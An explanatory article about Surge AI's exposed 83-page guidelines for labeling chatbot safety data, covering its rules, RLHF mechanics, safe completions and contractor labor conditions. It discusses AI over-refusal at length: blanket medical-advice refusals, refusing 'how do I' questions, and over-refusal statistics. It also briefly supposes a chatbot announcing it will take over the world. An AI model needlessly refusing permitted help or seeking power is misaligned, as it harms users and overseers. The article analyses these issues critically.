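# Surge AI's exposed guidelines for labeling AI safety training data

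## The document, the company and the work it governed

"Updated Safety Guidance" is an 83-page internal document of Surge AI, a San Francisco company that sells data labeling, in which paid workers write, rate or sort the examples developers use to train and test AI models. It gives instructions for judging whether a chatbot's answers are safe, on subjects including medical advice, sexually explicit content, violence and hate speech. The document became public knowledge on July 15, 2025, when Inc. magazine published Sam Blum's report, *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public*. The file was on Google Docs, where anyone with the link could open it. Surge took it down after Inc. contacted the company.

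The document was last updated on July 16, 2024, a day short of a year before the story ran. According to Inc., Surge intended it for contractors, whom it pays by the task or the hour to label data. Labeling guidelines are the written rules and examples that these contractors must follow. The word "Updated" in the title refers to a revision of earlier rules. The introduction says the changes mostly loosened what chatbots could do. A Surge spokesperson told the magazine that the document was old and had been used only for internal research. Blum's report does not explain how he got the link, how long the file had been publicly accessible, or whether anyone outside the company had opened it before him.

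### Surge AI and DataAnnotation.Tech

Edwin Chen founded Surge in 2020 after about a decade working on content moderation and recommendation algorithms at Twitter, Google and Facebook. He started it with a couple of million dollars of his own savings, according to Contrary Research's *Surge AI*, a company profile current to August 2026, and took no money from investors. Five years later, few people outside the industry had heard of the company. *The Little-Known Startup That Has Surged Past Scale AI*, a June 2025 article by Palazzolo and Weinberg, described data labeling as a long-obscure part of Silicon Valley in which firms such as Google and OpenAI pay outsiders to grade their models' output.

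By then Surge was a large company, though an obscure one. Reuters' *Scale AI's bigger rival Surge AI seeks up to $1 billion* (2025) put its 2024 revenue at over $1 billion, against $870 million for Scale AI, its better-known competitor. Later accounts give $1.2 billion for the same year. The Reuters story appeared two weeks before Blum's and reported that Chen was seeking outside capital for the first time, at a valuation above $15 billion. The exposure was awkward because Surge was then presenting itself to investors as the careful, expensive option in its trade.

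Inc. named Google and OpenAI among the clients that buy Surge's labeled data. Contrary Research adds Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral AI, and reports that Meta spent $150 million with Surge in 2024 and that Google's contract grew to more than $100 million a year. Surge took on safety work early. One of its first jobs for OpenAI was to fine-tune models to detect harmful responses, according to TBPN Digest's *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI* (2025). On its website, Surge has advertised labeled data for content moderation and for red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave to find its weak points.

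The contractors come through a subsidiary, DataAnnotation.Tech, whose site offers the chance to "get paid training AI on your own schedule." *Meet Edwin Chen, MIT graduate and youngest billionaire* (Nguyen, 2025) reports that Surge works with more than one million contractors, by Chen's own count. Applicants take tests that imitate the job, and Surge then checks the quality of their work with hidden quizzes, manual review and software. In mid-2025 the subsidiary advertised starting pay of $20 an hour. By August 2026 it advertised $25 to $50 for general work, and $75 to $150 for specialists in fields such as medicine and law. According to Contrary Research, the DataAnnotation site does not mention Surge by name.

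Surge has changed in some ways since the exposure, though Chen still runs it. As of August 2026, it had announced no completed investment round and no revenue figure more recent than 2024. Its biggest product is now the reinforcement-learning environment, a simulated workplace in which an AI agent attempts tasks and receives a score. The company also publishes tests of professional skill, such as *DAYJOB* (2026), which has agents work on 50 simulated tax cases. "Updated Safety Guidance" governed an older line of business, judging chatbot answers one at a time. Contrary Research reports that OpenAI dropped Surge during 2025 but gives no month, so it is unclear whether OpenAI was still buying from Surge when Blum listed it as a client in July.

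### How a safety label reaches a chatbot

In a hypothetical example, someone asks a chatbot which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, and the model produces two answers. In the first, it explains that bleach and ammonia give off toxic fumes when mixed. In the second, it declines to discuss dangerous chemicals.

A contractor reads both answers and uses the labeling guidelines to give each a safety label, which records whether the answer breaks a safety rule and, if so, which one. If the guidelines allow warnings about household hazards, neither answer breaks a rule, and the contractor marks the first as better because it is more useful. The second is an over-refusal, meaning the chatbot turned down a request it could have answered without harm.

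A single verdict has almost no effect on a model, so developers collect many and use them in two main ways. In fine-tuning, the developer trains an existing model further on chosen examples, here the answers that contractors approved, so that similar answers become more likely. The other method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), needs an extra step. Contractors at Surge compared different responses to the same question, recorded which was better and explained why. The feature article *Feeding the machine* reports that OpenAI trained a second model on such ratings when making ChatGPT, and that this model rewarded ChatGPT for answers it predicted people would like.

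In the usual design, this second model, the reward model, gives every answer a numerical score. The developer adjusts the model until the gap between two answers' scores predicts how often contractors prefer one to the other. If answer A scores r(A) and answer B scores r(B), the predicted chance that a contractor picks A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give A a 50 percent chance, and a lead of one point gives it about a 73 percent chance. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores, including answers to questions that no contractor saw.

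So a single line in the guidelines can matter a good deal. If the rule in the example counted any mention of a toxic mixture as unsafe, the same contractor, working just as carefully, would reject the warning and accept the refusal. The reward model would score refusals higher, and the finished chatbot would tend to turn away a parent who asks which products under the sink to keep apart. More careful contractors would not fix this, because they would apply the bad rule more consistently.

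Developers can also use safety labels to train a separate filter or to test a finished model without changing it. The passages Blum quoted show that contractors were "marking things as unsafe" and that "Unrelated to Safety" was among the available labels, but they do not show which of these uses the labels were for.

### Labeling guidelines, usage policies and behavior statements

Labeling guidelines serve a different purpose from the two main kinds of rules that AI developers publish, but readers can easily mistake a document like Surge's for a chatbot's official rules.

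A behavior statement describes how a developer wants its model to respond, whereas a usage policy covers the conduct of customers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a behavior statement, and it refers readers to separate usage policies for what the company expects of people who use ChatGPT. It also states that the models OpenAI has released do not yet fully match it.

Confusing the two kinds leads to mistakes. When OpenAI reworded its usage policies on legal and medical advice in October 2025, some lawyers celebrated because they thought it had banned ChatGPT from giving legal advice. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) pointed out that the chatbot still drafted contracts for anyone who asked. The new wording covered what users could do with the product and did little to change its answers.

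Behavior statements are harder to separate from labeling guidelines. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* presented the first draft of the company's statement on May 8, 2024, about ten weeks before Surge last updated its guidance. OpenAI meant the draft partly as guidelines for the researchers and data labelers who produce RLHF data, according to RTInsights' *OpenAI's New Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning and Fine-tuning*. On that account, the two documents had overlapping readerships. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, says the statement is also meant to let outsiders see and discuss the intended behavior. Surge wrote for people inside its own system, and the public saw its text because of a sharing setting.

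A rule in Surge's guidance is therefore weak evidence of what any particular chatbot did in 2024. A client could discard some of the labels it bought, mix them with labels from other suppliers, or train the model further afterwards. The rule is much better evidence of what Surge asked labelers to do.

### What is left of the text

No public copy of "Updated Safety Guidance" seems to have survived, as searches for its title and several of the quoted phrases find none. Blum's article is still traceable, and the *Surge AI* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki cites an archived version from July 23, 2025. Later coverage adds no new text from the document. Futurism, for example, relied entirely on Blum's report. It named Anthropic's Claude as a model that Surge's contractors help train, but this describes Surge's business in general and does not show that the guidance was for Anthropic. Blum did not link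 the document to any particular client.

Around ten quoted passages remain, some only a few words long, totaling roughly 200 words. If the 83 pages held 250 words each, that is about 1 percent of the document. The passages are unlikely to be representative, since a reporter picks those that readers will find striking.

Blum's coverage is also uneven. He listed sexually explicit content among the document's subjects but didn't quote or paraphrase any rule about it. The missing pages may well deal with topics absent from his article, such as suicide, fraud or elections, so readers can't infer anything from their absence. Even a quoted rule that sounds absolute could have had exceptions a page later.

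Blum's paraphrases should be read more cautiously than his quotations. He wrote that the document treats superintelligent AI as no cause for concern, but the sentence he quoted in support only tells contractors how to label claims that AI will take over the world. A company that was very worried about superintelligence could still give that instruction if it did not consider such claims dangerous content.

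## Where the guidelines divided acceptable answers from unsafe ones

The rules that Inc. quoted deal with crime and weapons, jokes about gay people, medicine, and claims that AI will take over the world. Surge attached easy-to-label examples to most of them. The hard cases below are hypothetical and do not come from the document. They show the less obvious decisions a contractor would have faced with only the quoted text as guidance.

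### Instructions and descriptions

As a general rule, Surge barred chatbots from encouraging illegal or violent behavior that could harm the user or others, but allowed them to describe in broad terms how people commit crimes. A chatbot should refuse to answer "how do I break into an office building?" but could respond to "how do people break into office buildings?" with "a general, high-level explanation of avoiding security and looking for unsecured entrances." Similarly, it could not give instructions for making a 3D gun, but it could discuss "how guns are manufactured, kinds of guns, specifications, comparisons among weapons."

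Futurism objected that "illegal" is a vague standard because laws differ between countries. The wording of the break-in examples is a bigger problem. A shopkeeper who has locked the keys inside might ask, "How do I get into my own shop?" Someone planning to burgle the office building across the street might ask how people get into office buildings with a badge reader and a single night guard. A contractor who judged the questions by whether they said "I" or "people" would turn away the shopkeeper and help the would-be burglar. A burglar who was refused could also change two words and ask again.

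The best defense of the rule is that the permitted answer stays general. Any reader of crime novels knows that burglars look for unlocked doors, and a chatbot that repeats this has not planned a burglary. On this reading, "how do I" is shorthand for a plan and "how do people" for an overview, and the user who mentioned the badge reader would get only the overview. But if the overview is harmless, it is also harmless to the person who asked "how do I", and refusing to give it protects nobody. Surge could reply that a chatbot seems to go along with a crime if it answers "how do I" at all, and that Surge's general rule was about encouragement. That seems to justify a different tone more than a refusal.

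*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of how much wording matters in practice. It describes two versions of a request to OpenAI's o3 model for technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model answered in full when the request read like an engineering calculation, and refused when it began "Tell me how to". This was a single pair of prompts, chosen as an illustration.

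In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in 20 models, using 115 ambiguous requests, each worded five ways. On average, a model answered all five wordings safely for 53 percent of the requests. For 25 percent, it answered some wordings safely and others unsafely, and for the rest, all its answers were unsafe.

The same experiment is also relevant to the defense that general answers are safe. An AI grader judged 58 percent of the high-level answers unsafe, compared with 52 percent of the answers that simply did what the user asked. When the model turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that, the grader judged only 19 percent of the answers unsafe. For the break-in question, this might mean explaining how to secure an office. Uppaal and colleagues suggest that an abstract answer can still reveal useful mechanisms and weak points. They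 also found that models stayed safe less consistently when users wanted an explanation than when they wanted a step-by-step plan, the opposite of what one would expect from Surge's rule.

These figures need some caution because the grader's harm scores differed most from those of human raters on exactly these ambiguous requests. Models may also give more general answers when a request is riskier to begin with, so the 58 percent does not show that being general makes an answer worse. It does suggest that a contractor has to check what an overview contains before approving it. The break-in answer is the only quoted guidance on how general an answer must be.

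### Demeaning essays and harmless jokes

Under the hate-speech rules, a chatbot had to refuse a request for an essay about "gay people all wanting to push the gay agenda on us." It could answer "what's a good joke about gay people?" as long as the joke was not insulting and did not put gay people at risk of harm. Surge noted that being gay is a protected characteristic, but it allowed the joke because the user "could be looking for inoffensive humor," such as "a joke about straight French fries and gay French fries that isn't insulting."

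This distinction is easier to defend than the one about burglary. A chatbot can't write the requested essay without asserting the demeaning claim that all gay people share a hostile plan. The joke request leaves the content open, so the chatbot can answer with a harmless joke without guessing why the user asked.

The guidelines are harder to apply when a user asks about a demeaning claim without wanting the chatbot to endorse it. A student might ask for an essay on where the phrase "gay agenda" came from and why it persuaded people. A contractor who matched the topic to Surge's example would call for a refusal, while one who considered what the essay would assert would probably allow it, since historians write such essays.

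Jokes about people can be hard to classify. A gay comedian who asks for material that mocks his own dating life may want something a little insulting, but the same lines would read differently if a bully sent them to a classmate. Surge's sample joke is about French fries, so it doesn't help a contractor decide whether gentle teasing counts as an insult.

### Medical advice

Surge wrote that "medical advice is always prohibited/never allowed" and told reviewers to "serve a punt disclaimer" instead, which is a set reply that declines to answer and sends the user elsewhere. Surge's example was "I am not able to provide medical advice, please consult a healthcare professional."

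An absolute ban is easy to apply only if everyone agrees on what it covers. "What is ibuprofen?" looks like a request for information, and "I have high blood pressure and a headache, so can I take ibuprofen?" looks like a request for advice. "Is ibuprofen safe for people with high blood pressure?" is harder to classify. It is general in form, but most people who ask it have high blood pressure or know someone who does, and they will act on the answer. A contractor could apply the test from the burglary rule, allowing questions about "people" and declining questions about "I". That would be consistent, but users could again get the same facts by changing the pronoun.

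According to Inc., the instructions also stressed professional expertise and consensus in science and medicine. This suggests that Surge expected chatbots to answer some medical questions, since a standard for medical answers would be of little use if chatbots declined to give any. The passages that Inc. quoted don't show where Surge drew the line between answering and declining.

The ban on medical advice is most harmful in an emergency. If a user writes that her father's face has suddenly drooped on one side and his speech is slurred, the useful answer is to call an ambulance at once, but that is medical advice. Surge's sample punt would tell her to consult a healthcare professional, which is true but not urgent, and she may lose time finding out what the symptoms mean.

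Other rule-writers have tried to separate information from advice without banning a whole subject. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists OpenAI's rule that its models should "provide information without giving regulated advice." This rule gives the user more than declining to answer would, but it does not solve the ibuprofen problem. Ziad Reslan, who works on product policy at OpenAI, told a Harvard class that "wherever you draw the line you create edge cases," according to notes by two students, Yang and Crosier Samuel. A total ban also creates edge cases, because someone still has to decide which questions count as medical.

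### Claims that AI will take over the world

Surge told contractors to mark claims of AI taking over the world as "Unrelated to Safety," writing that such claims are "not a dangerous content violation."

Inc. read this as a dismissal of worries about superintelligent AI, although the document does not use the term. Thomas le Bonniec, a doctoral researcher at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris who studies AI and digital labor, argued that leaving all-powerful AI off the list of dangerous topics shows how a "techno-solutionist" way of thinking "is baked into this model." Techno-solutionism is the belief that technology can fix most problems, including those it creates. Le Bonniec has a point in that a list of dangers reflects what its writers consider dangerous.

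On the narrower reading mentioned earlier, labelers apply the rule to the content of a conversation without judging the risk it describes. A chatbot that discusses a user's prediction that AI will seize power doesn't teach anyone how to hurt people. A prediction that an asteroid will hit the Earth would presumably get the same label.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly separates the two matters. It reports on harmful answers under "Safe Completions" and has a separate alignment section on whether the model respects security boundaries and stays within its authorized scope. A developer can evidently worry about AI that escapes control without treating talk about it as dangerous content. The narrower reading also fits Surge's phrase "dangerous content violation" better than Inc.'s reading does. Le Bonniec may be right about attitudes in the industry, but Surge's sentence is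 poor evidence of them.

Even on the narrower reading, the rule could produce wrong labels. If a user writes that AI will soon kill everyone, so there is no reason to go on living, the prediction is out of scope, but the message may be a sign of suicide risk. A contractor who labeled it by topic would miss that. Read literally, the rule also covers a chatbot's announcement that it intends to take over the world, so the contractor would mark that answer as unrelated to safety, even though the developer would very much want to see it.

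### The instruction to allow more

In the introduction, Surge told contractors that most of its revisions "allow the chatbots to do MORE than we allowed them to do before" (capitals in the original). It then told contractors who kept marking answers unsafe when they personally thought the answers were fine, "You may well be misreading the rules or overthinking it."

The quoted part of the introduction warns contractors about rejecting harmless answers, but not about approving harmful ones. It does not give a reason, though concern about over-refusal is the obvious candidate.

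How strongly guidelines should discourage refusals depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let p be the chance that a user means harm, H the damage if the chatbot helps such a user, and B what an honest user loses through a refusal. Refusing does less harm on average when p × H is larger than (1 − p) × B. If H is 99 times B, the chatbot should refuse once the chance of bad intent passes 1 percent. If H and B are equal, it should answer until that chance reaches 50 percent. Nobody can measure these quantities very precisely, but the comparison explains why a looser rule could make sense for a general question about burglary and still be reckless for instructions on making a weapon. Giving only a general answer lowers H because it leaves out the operational detail.

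Surge's warning is hard to reconcile with its medical rule. A contractor may well think it fine for a chatbot to say whether people with high blood pressure can take ibuprofen. The introduction suggests that a contractor who marks this answer unsafe has probably misread something, but the ban on medical advice suggests that unsafe is the correct label. The quoted passages also don't show how much Surge loosened its rules, because none of them gives the earlier version. "MORE" could mean a few new kinds of joke or a large change across many subjects.

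Later work supports the view that training strongly affects over-refusal. Yang and Crosier Samuel describe an experiment in which Hugh Van Deventer used OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, to compare an open model with a safety-trained version of it. He tested both under several system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Having no system prompt or a very brief one tended to increase over-refusal, but the choice of prompt made far less difference than the training. The experiment was a small classroom exercise, but its result fits with Surge's decision to correct its contractors, whose labels are used before a model reaches the public.

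Over-refusal was still a concern in 2026. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), by the Oversight Board, which Meta funded to rule on disputed speech decisions, reported that chatbots' refusals take many forms and can confuse users.

### Safe completions

In the paper OpenAI published on August 11, 2025, less than a month after Inc.'s story, Yuan and colleagues describe an older OpenAI policy that resembles Surge's rule on burglary. Under that policy, the model refused prompts that sought, or too closely resembled, "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing. They replaced it with safe completion, which trains the model on whether its answer is safe instead of on whether to comply or refuse.

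The new standard for wrongdoing is "meaningful facilitation", meaning help that would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. For example, the paper says the model may answer a question about car thieves' most effective strategies with a broad overview of commonly known methods. Surge allowed very similar answers about office burglars, but under the new standard a user who asks for instructions can also get an overview or some safer help. Stated intent still counts, so someone who says "I want to blow up this building" should get a refusal, even for general information that the policy would otherwise permit.

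In training, each answer receives a helpfulness score and a safety score, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is the product of the two. In an invented example based on the break-in question, a detailed plan might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. An answer that declines to give a plan but explains how to reach a locksmith or the building's manager might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. A bare refusal is therefore no longer the highest-scoring answer to a risky question.

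Yuan and colleagues tested this on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. GPT-5 Thinking, trained with safe completions, gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones. Because those two models differ in many other ways, the team also trained a pair that differed only in the safety method. Human reviewers compared the pair on 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior and judged 90 percent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87 percent for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 percent. In the automated grading, though, the safe-completion model did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing.

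The method doesn't solve the problem of what a general answer may contain. Uppaal and colleagues asked models what kind of response would suit the ambiguous requests they had answered unsafely. GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, often identified a limited answer or a refusal as suitable, although it had given the unsafe detail the first time. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a more cautious alternative, in which models refuse the same requests but give more explanatory and constructive refusals. In medicine, that would improve on Surge's punt without lifting the ban.

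OpenAI still uses safe completions and has added to them. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to refuse harmless ones. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a change from May that gives the user's intent more weight again. A separate model writes short notes about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT can use them in later conversations. With these notes, GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses improved by 52 percent in OpenAI's tests of risk to other people. ChatGPT could now give a more guarded answer to a question about how people break into buildings if the user had earlier threatened someone who worked in one. Surge's quoted examples are all single questions with no earlier conversation.

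OpenAI has since become stricter about descriptions as well as instructions on some subjects. On October 30, 2026, it announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, even if the information is available elsewhere online and regardless of the user's age or reason for asking, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026) reported that OpenAI also plans to give users it classifies as teenagers narrower answers about weapons and security systems, including in chats that seem harmless. The answers Surge permitted about guns and office buildings would probably both fall under those limits.

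## What the document shows about leaving safety judgments to contractors

Critics of Surge's guidance argued mainly about labor. They said that contractors' labels shape what chatbots say, that the rules leave contractors with hard decisions, and that working conditions leave contractors badly placed to make them. Futurism concluded that chatbots' conscience "is outsourced." The claim about working conditions is the hardest to apply to Surge, because most published accounts come from people who labeled for other companies.

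### What a label changes

DataAnnotation tells applicants in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that their work "directly influences how AI models learn and improve." On its 2026 recruiting page for generalists, the company promises that every correction becomes a training signal for the next generation of models.

Google has described similar work very differently. It uses thousands of contractors from the Hitachi-owned company GlobalLogic to rate answers from its chatbot Gemini and other AI products. Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former GlobalLogic workers for a September 2025 article in The Guardian, which the sociologist Antonio Casilli reprinted on his website (Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*). Google told Bansal that the ratings are among "many aggregated data points" for measuring its systems and that they "do not directly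 impact our algorithms or models."

Both companies had reasons to describe the work as they did. DataAnnotation was recruiting, and Google was answering workers who said that they were underpaid and that its products were unsafe. Even if Google's statement is accurate, contractors' ratings could still have a large indirect effect. If a developer tests two versions of a chatbot and releases the one that contractors rate as safer, the ratings determine which version the public gets, even though they don't alter either model. RLHF is also indirect in a sense, because it works through a reward model.

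The link is easier to see at OpenAI. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) drew on leaked instruction guides and found that contractors were rating and critiquing ChatGPT's answers to make it flatter users less and stop presenting itself as a person.

In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a contractor who had worked for several AI companies admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. The contractor doubted that this made much difference when hundreds of others were rating too, which is probably right about one person. A line in the guidelines would make more difference, because every contractor on the project follows it. The critics' claim about influence therefore applies more to whoever wrote Surge's rules than to the people who followed them.

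### Guessing what a user wants

Thomas le Bonniec, a digital-labor researcher, told Inc. that there is "a very murky, gray zone" in what chatbots may say. He argued that contractors have to work out whether a prompt comes from curiosity or dangerous intent, and that this challenges the common belief that their work is unskilled. Surge responded that many of its annotators have advanced degrees.

That response supports le Bonniec's argument more than it rebuts it. Surge's business depends on the idea that good labeling takes knowledge. In 2022 it relabeled GoEmotions, a Google dataset of Reddit posts sorted by emotion, and judged 30 percent of the original labels severely wrong, according to Contrary Research. Google had sent the posts to workers in India, who labeled a sarcastic remark about cold McDonald's food as love. The example is convincing, even though Surge had an interest in finding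 fault with a cheaper workforce. Labeling the remark correctly required familiarity with American sarcasm, which people don't gain from a doctorate.

A doctorate also doesn't help a contractor judge what a user intends. A chemist can check whether an answer about cleaning products is accurate, but has no special insight into why the user asked. Surge's medical rule made expertise almost irrelevant, since a doctor and a history student were both supposed to reject any answer that gave medical advice. One advantage of the ban is that someone with no medical training can apply it to the clear cases.

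Google asked more of its contractors. In December 2024, it stopped letting those who worked on Gemini skip prompts outside their expertise, including medical ones. It told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer who joined GlobalLogic that fall, told Bansal that she once had to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer, a subject she knew little about. A developer that wants chatbots to give useful medical answers needs reviewers who can recognize wrong ones, so loosening a rule like Surge's would make the choice of contractor matter more.

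### Rules at Scale AI and GlobalLogic

Surge gave contractors' own opinions a small role. It told them that if they were marking too much as unsafe against their own view, they might have misread the rules. Scale AI forbade personal judgment altogether in its guide for a project called "Air Galoshes." Such a ban is attractive because clients want consistent labels that don't depend on whether a contractor is easily shocked.

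A ban on judgment works only as far as the rules are complete. A contractor can't apply Surge's phrase "not insulting" to a joke without deciding what counts as an insult. If the guidelines also forbade personal judgment, the contractor would still have to judge what whoever wrote the rule would have found insulting, and that guess would be harder to explain to a reviewer.

GlobalLogic's rules for Google show how a company can remove some of the guesswork. In April 2025, GlobalLogic gave contractors new guidelines, which Bansal saw. Repeating hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material, violence, gore or lies did not count as a safety violation as long as the model had not generated the material itself. Rachael Sawyer, a contractor in Texas, said the rule on racial slurs had already changed in February to let the model repeat a slur the user had typed, though it still could not introduce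 one.

This test is easy to apply because a contractor only has to compare the answer with the prompt. It also gives sensible results in some cases, such as when someone needs an exact translation of an abusive message they received. But the same label would apply if a chatbot corrected the spelling of a cruel message that the user planned to send to a classmate. A contractor who noticed the difference would have no way to record the second answer as a safety violation.

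Google told Bansal that its policies on hate speech had not changed. In December 2024, however, it had added a clause to its prohibited-use policy that allowed exceptions where the public benefit substantially outweighed the harm, as in art or education. Google's statement and Sawyer's account could both be true, because a company can change what contractors must mark as unsafe without changing its policy for users. Applying the exception also requires context that, as Bansal noted, a contractor may not have.

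### Pay and working conditions

Futurism described data labelers as typically overworked and underpaid, and found it peculiar that people in some of the poorest places on Earth manage the ethics of expensive technology products. There is good evidence for this picture of the industry in general. An AFP investigation by Daxia Rojas, reprinted in Casilli's *New Report by AFP*, found that AI training work generally pays a few dollars and that workers from Kenya to Colombia were campaigning for better terms. According to Contrary Research, most of Surge's competitors pay about $5 an hour.

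No public figures show where the people who used "Updated Safety Guidance" lived. Surge told Fortson (2025), in *The army of fact-checkers marking AI's homework*, that most of its workforce lives in English-speaking countries in North America and Europe, and that pay runs from $20 to $500 an hour. DataAnnotation limits coding projects to six English-speaking countries but offers general projects worldwide, and Contrary Research counts contractors in 50 countries. In June 2025, five weeks before Inc.'s story, DataAnnotation (2025) asked applicants for fluent English and a bachelor's degree, finished or in progress, and offered some of them a starting rate of $40 an hour instead of $20.

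Advertised rates can overstate earnings because they leave out unpaid time. A contractor who earns $20 an hour for ten hours, and spends another three waiting for tasks or reading instructions without pay, makes about $15.40 an hour overall. DataAnnotation claims on one page to have paid contractors over $20 million since 2020 and on another over $150 million, but it gives no figures on hours, so these totals are little help in estimating hourly earnings.

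Conditions elsewhere in the United States are often worse than DataAnnotation's advertisements suggest. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 American data workers, who reported a median wage of $15 an hour. More than half of those who worked to an estimated time per task said it was often too short for accurate work, and 87 percent of all respondents said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The survey was not specific to Surge, and people with grievances may have been more likely to answer it.

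GlobalLogic workers described similar pressure. Sawyer had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes. Another contractor's time limit fell from 30 minutes to 15, and in that time she had to read, check and rate about 500 words, sometimes more. Jackson-Artis heard at first that quality mattered more than speed. Two months later, she said, a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done."

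DataAnnotation advertises no quotas and lets contractors choose their hours, but its weak point seems to be support. SideHusl's *Data Annotation*, an independent review, found that contractors had nobody to ask when a task confused them. Those who did a project badly received no correction and stopped getting work. DataAnnotation warns that "subpar or problematic contributions" can cost people access to future projects. This arrangement is bad when safety rules are vague, because a contractor who misreads one may never find out. It also gives contractors a reason to choose the label they think a reviewer expects.

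Some contractors say they lost money they had already earned, as well as future work. In June 2024 one complained to the Better Business Bureau that DataAnnotation had banned them for violating its code of conduct, without saying what the violation was, and had left about $1,400 unpaid. The company had not responded, and nobody has verified the complaint. Sumability's *Data Labelers Fuel AI Boom But Face Uncertain Prospects*, a summary of a 2024 Time article about such sites, reports that many workers were happy with the pay, but some had lost their accounts while still owed large sums. Neither source shows how often this happened.

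### The misclassification suit

On May 20, 2025, a Surge worker filed a proposed class action in state court in San Francisco, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025). The suit alleges that Surge deliberately classified its annotators as independent contractors to deny them minimum wage, overtime and breaks. Clarkson Law Firm, which represents the worker, adds in *Clarkson Represents Surge AI Workers in Labor Law Class Action* that Surge kept rigid control over the work and expected people to train and learn about projects off the clock.

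The claim about unpaid preparation matters for safety labels as well as wages, because contractors who had to study guidelines without pay would have good reason to skim them. At 250 words a page, "Updated Safety Guidance" would take about an hour and a half to read, which is worth roughly $30 at DataAnnotation's starting rate. It isn't known whether Surge paid anyone to read it.

According to Clarkson Law Firm's *AI Taskers and Trainers*, California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and customarily runs an independent trade. The second condition looks especially hard for Surge to meet, because it sells labeled data and hires contractors to label it. Detailed guidelines could also count as evidence of control, although Surge might reply that it was specifying a product and leaving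 people free to decide when and how they worked.

Surge has called the suit "without merit." The case had entered arbitration by December 2025, according to Fortson, and Contrary Research described it as ongoing in August 2026. As of November 2026 there was no public ruling or settlement, so the allegations remain unproven.

### When contractors agree

A company can reduce labeling errors by having several contractors label the same answer and taking the majority label. Suppose three contractors each choose the correct label 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right 0.8³ = 51.2 percent of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4 percent of the time, so the majority is right 89.6 percent of the time. With eleven such contractors, the majority would be right about 98.8 percent of the time.

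Extra votes improve accuracy only if contractors make their mistakes independently. Suppose the guidelines allow general facts about ibuprofen, but all the contractors think "medical advice is always prohibited" covers them. All three would mark a correct answer unsafe, and so would all eleven. If such a shared misreading affects 10 percent of the answers, extra votes can't raise accuracy above 90 percent, and Surge would see complete agreement on the wrong labels. Its hidden quizzes could catch the error, but only if they covered that point and whoever wrote them had read the rule correctly.

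Careless contractors also weaken the vote. If one of the three picks a label at random, as the contractor who spoke to Cox did, the majority is right only 80 percent of the time, no better than one careful person working alone. If contractors secretly ask the same chatbot for its verdict, their votes will tend to repeat its mistakes. Cox found that companies working for OpenAI had fired several contractors for using AI.

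When two contractors at GlobalLogic disagreed, they held a consensus meeting. One contractor told Bansal that the more domineering person "bullied the other into changing their answers." Casilli, whom Bansal also interviewed, said that collaboration could improve accuracy but that people with more cultural capital or motivation might sway the group. Discussion can help when one contractor has noticed something the other missed, but it can also produce a label that appears to have both contractors' support when only one believes it is correct.

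### Rule changes and AI graders

Changing the guidelines can make older labels wrong, even if every contractor follows the rules perfectly. Suppose contractors make 10,000 comparisons between a bare refusal and a general overview of how burglars get into offices, 6,000 under an old rule that favored refusal and 4,000 under a new rule that favors the overview. A reward model trained on all of them learns that refusal wins 60 percent of the time. By the formula given earlier, it scores the refusal about 0.4 points higher, so the chatbot keeps learning to refuse something the current rules allow.

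When the rules change, the developer can discard the old labels, pay contractors to redo them, or record which version of the rules each label followed. Each option costs money or loses data, and frequent revisions increase these losses. One GlobalLogic contractor said the guidelines changed too quickly for anyone to enforce them consistently.

OpenAI researchers described another approach in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). They had found that labelers without detailed instructions fell back on their own assumptions. In an experiment on self-harm, some favored answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. The researchers instead broke the desired behavior into short statements that an AI grader could check, such as whether an answer contained an apology or passed judgment on the user. They specified which combinations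 were best for each kind of request and fitted a weight to each feature. They then added the weighted total to an ordinary score for helpfulness.

When the policy changed, the researchers could edit the rules and refit the weights without collecting a whole new set of human preferences. Their method scored 97.1 on a combined measure of avoiding unsafe answers and over-refusals, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human feedback. They still needed people to write the rules and label a small set of answers to check the grader.

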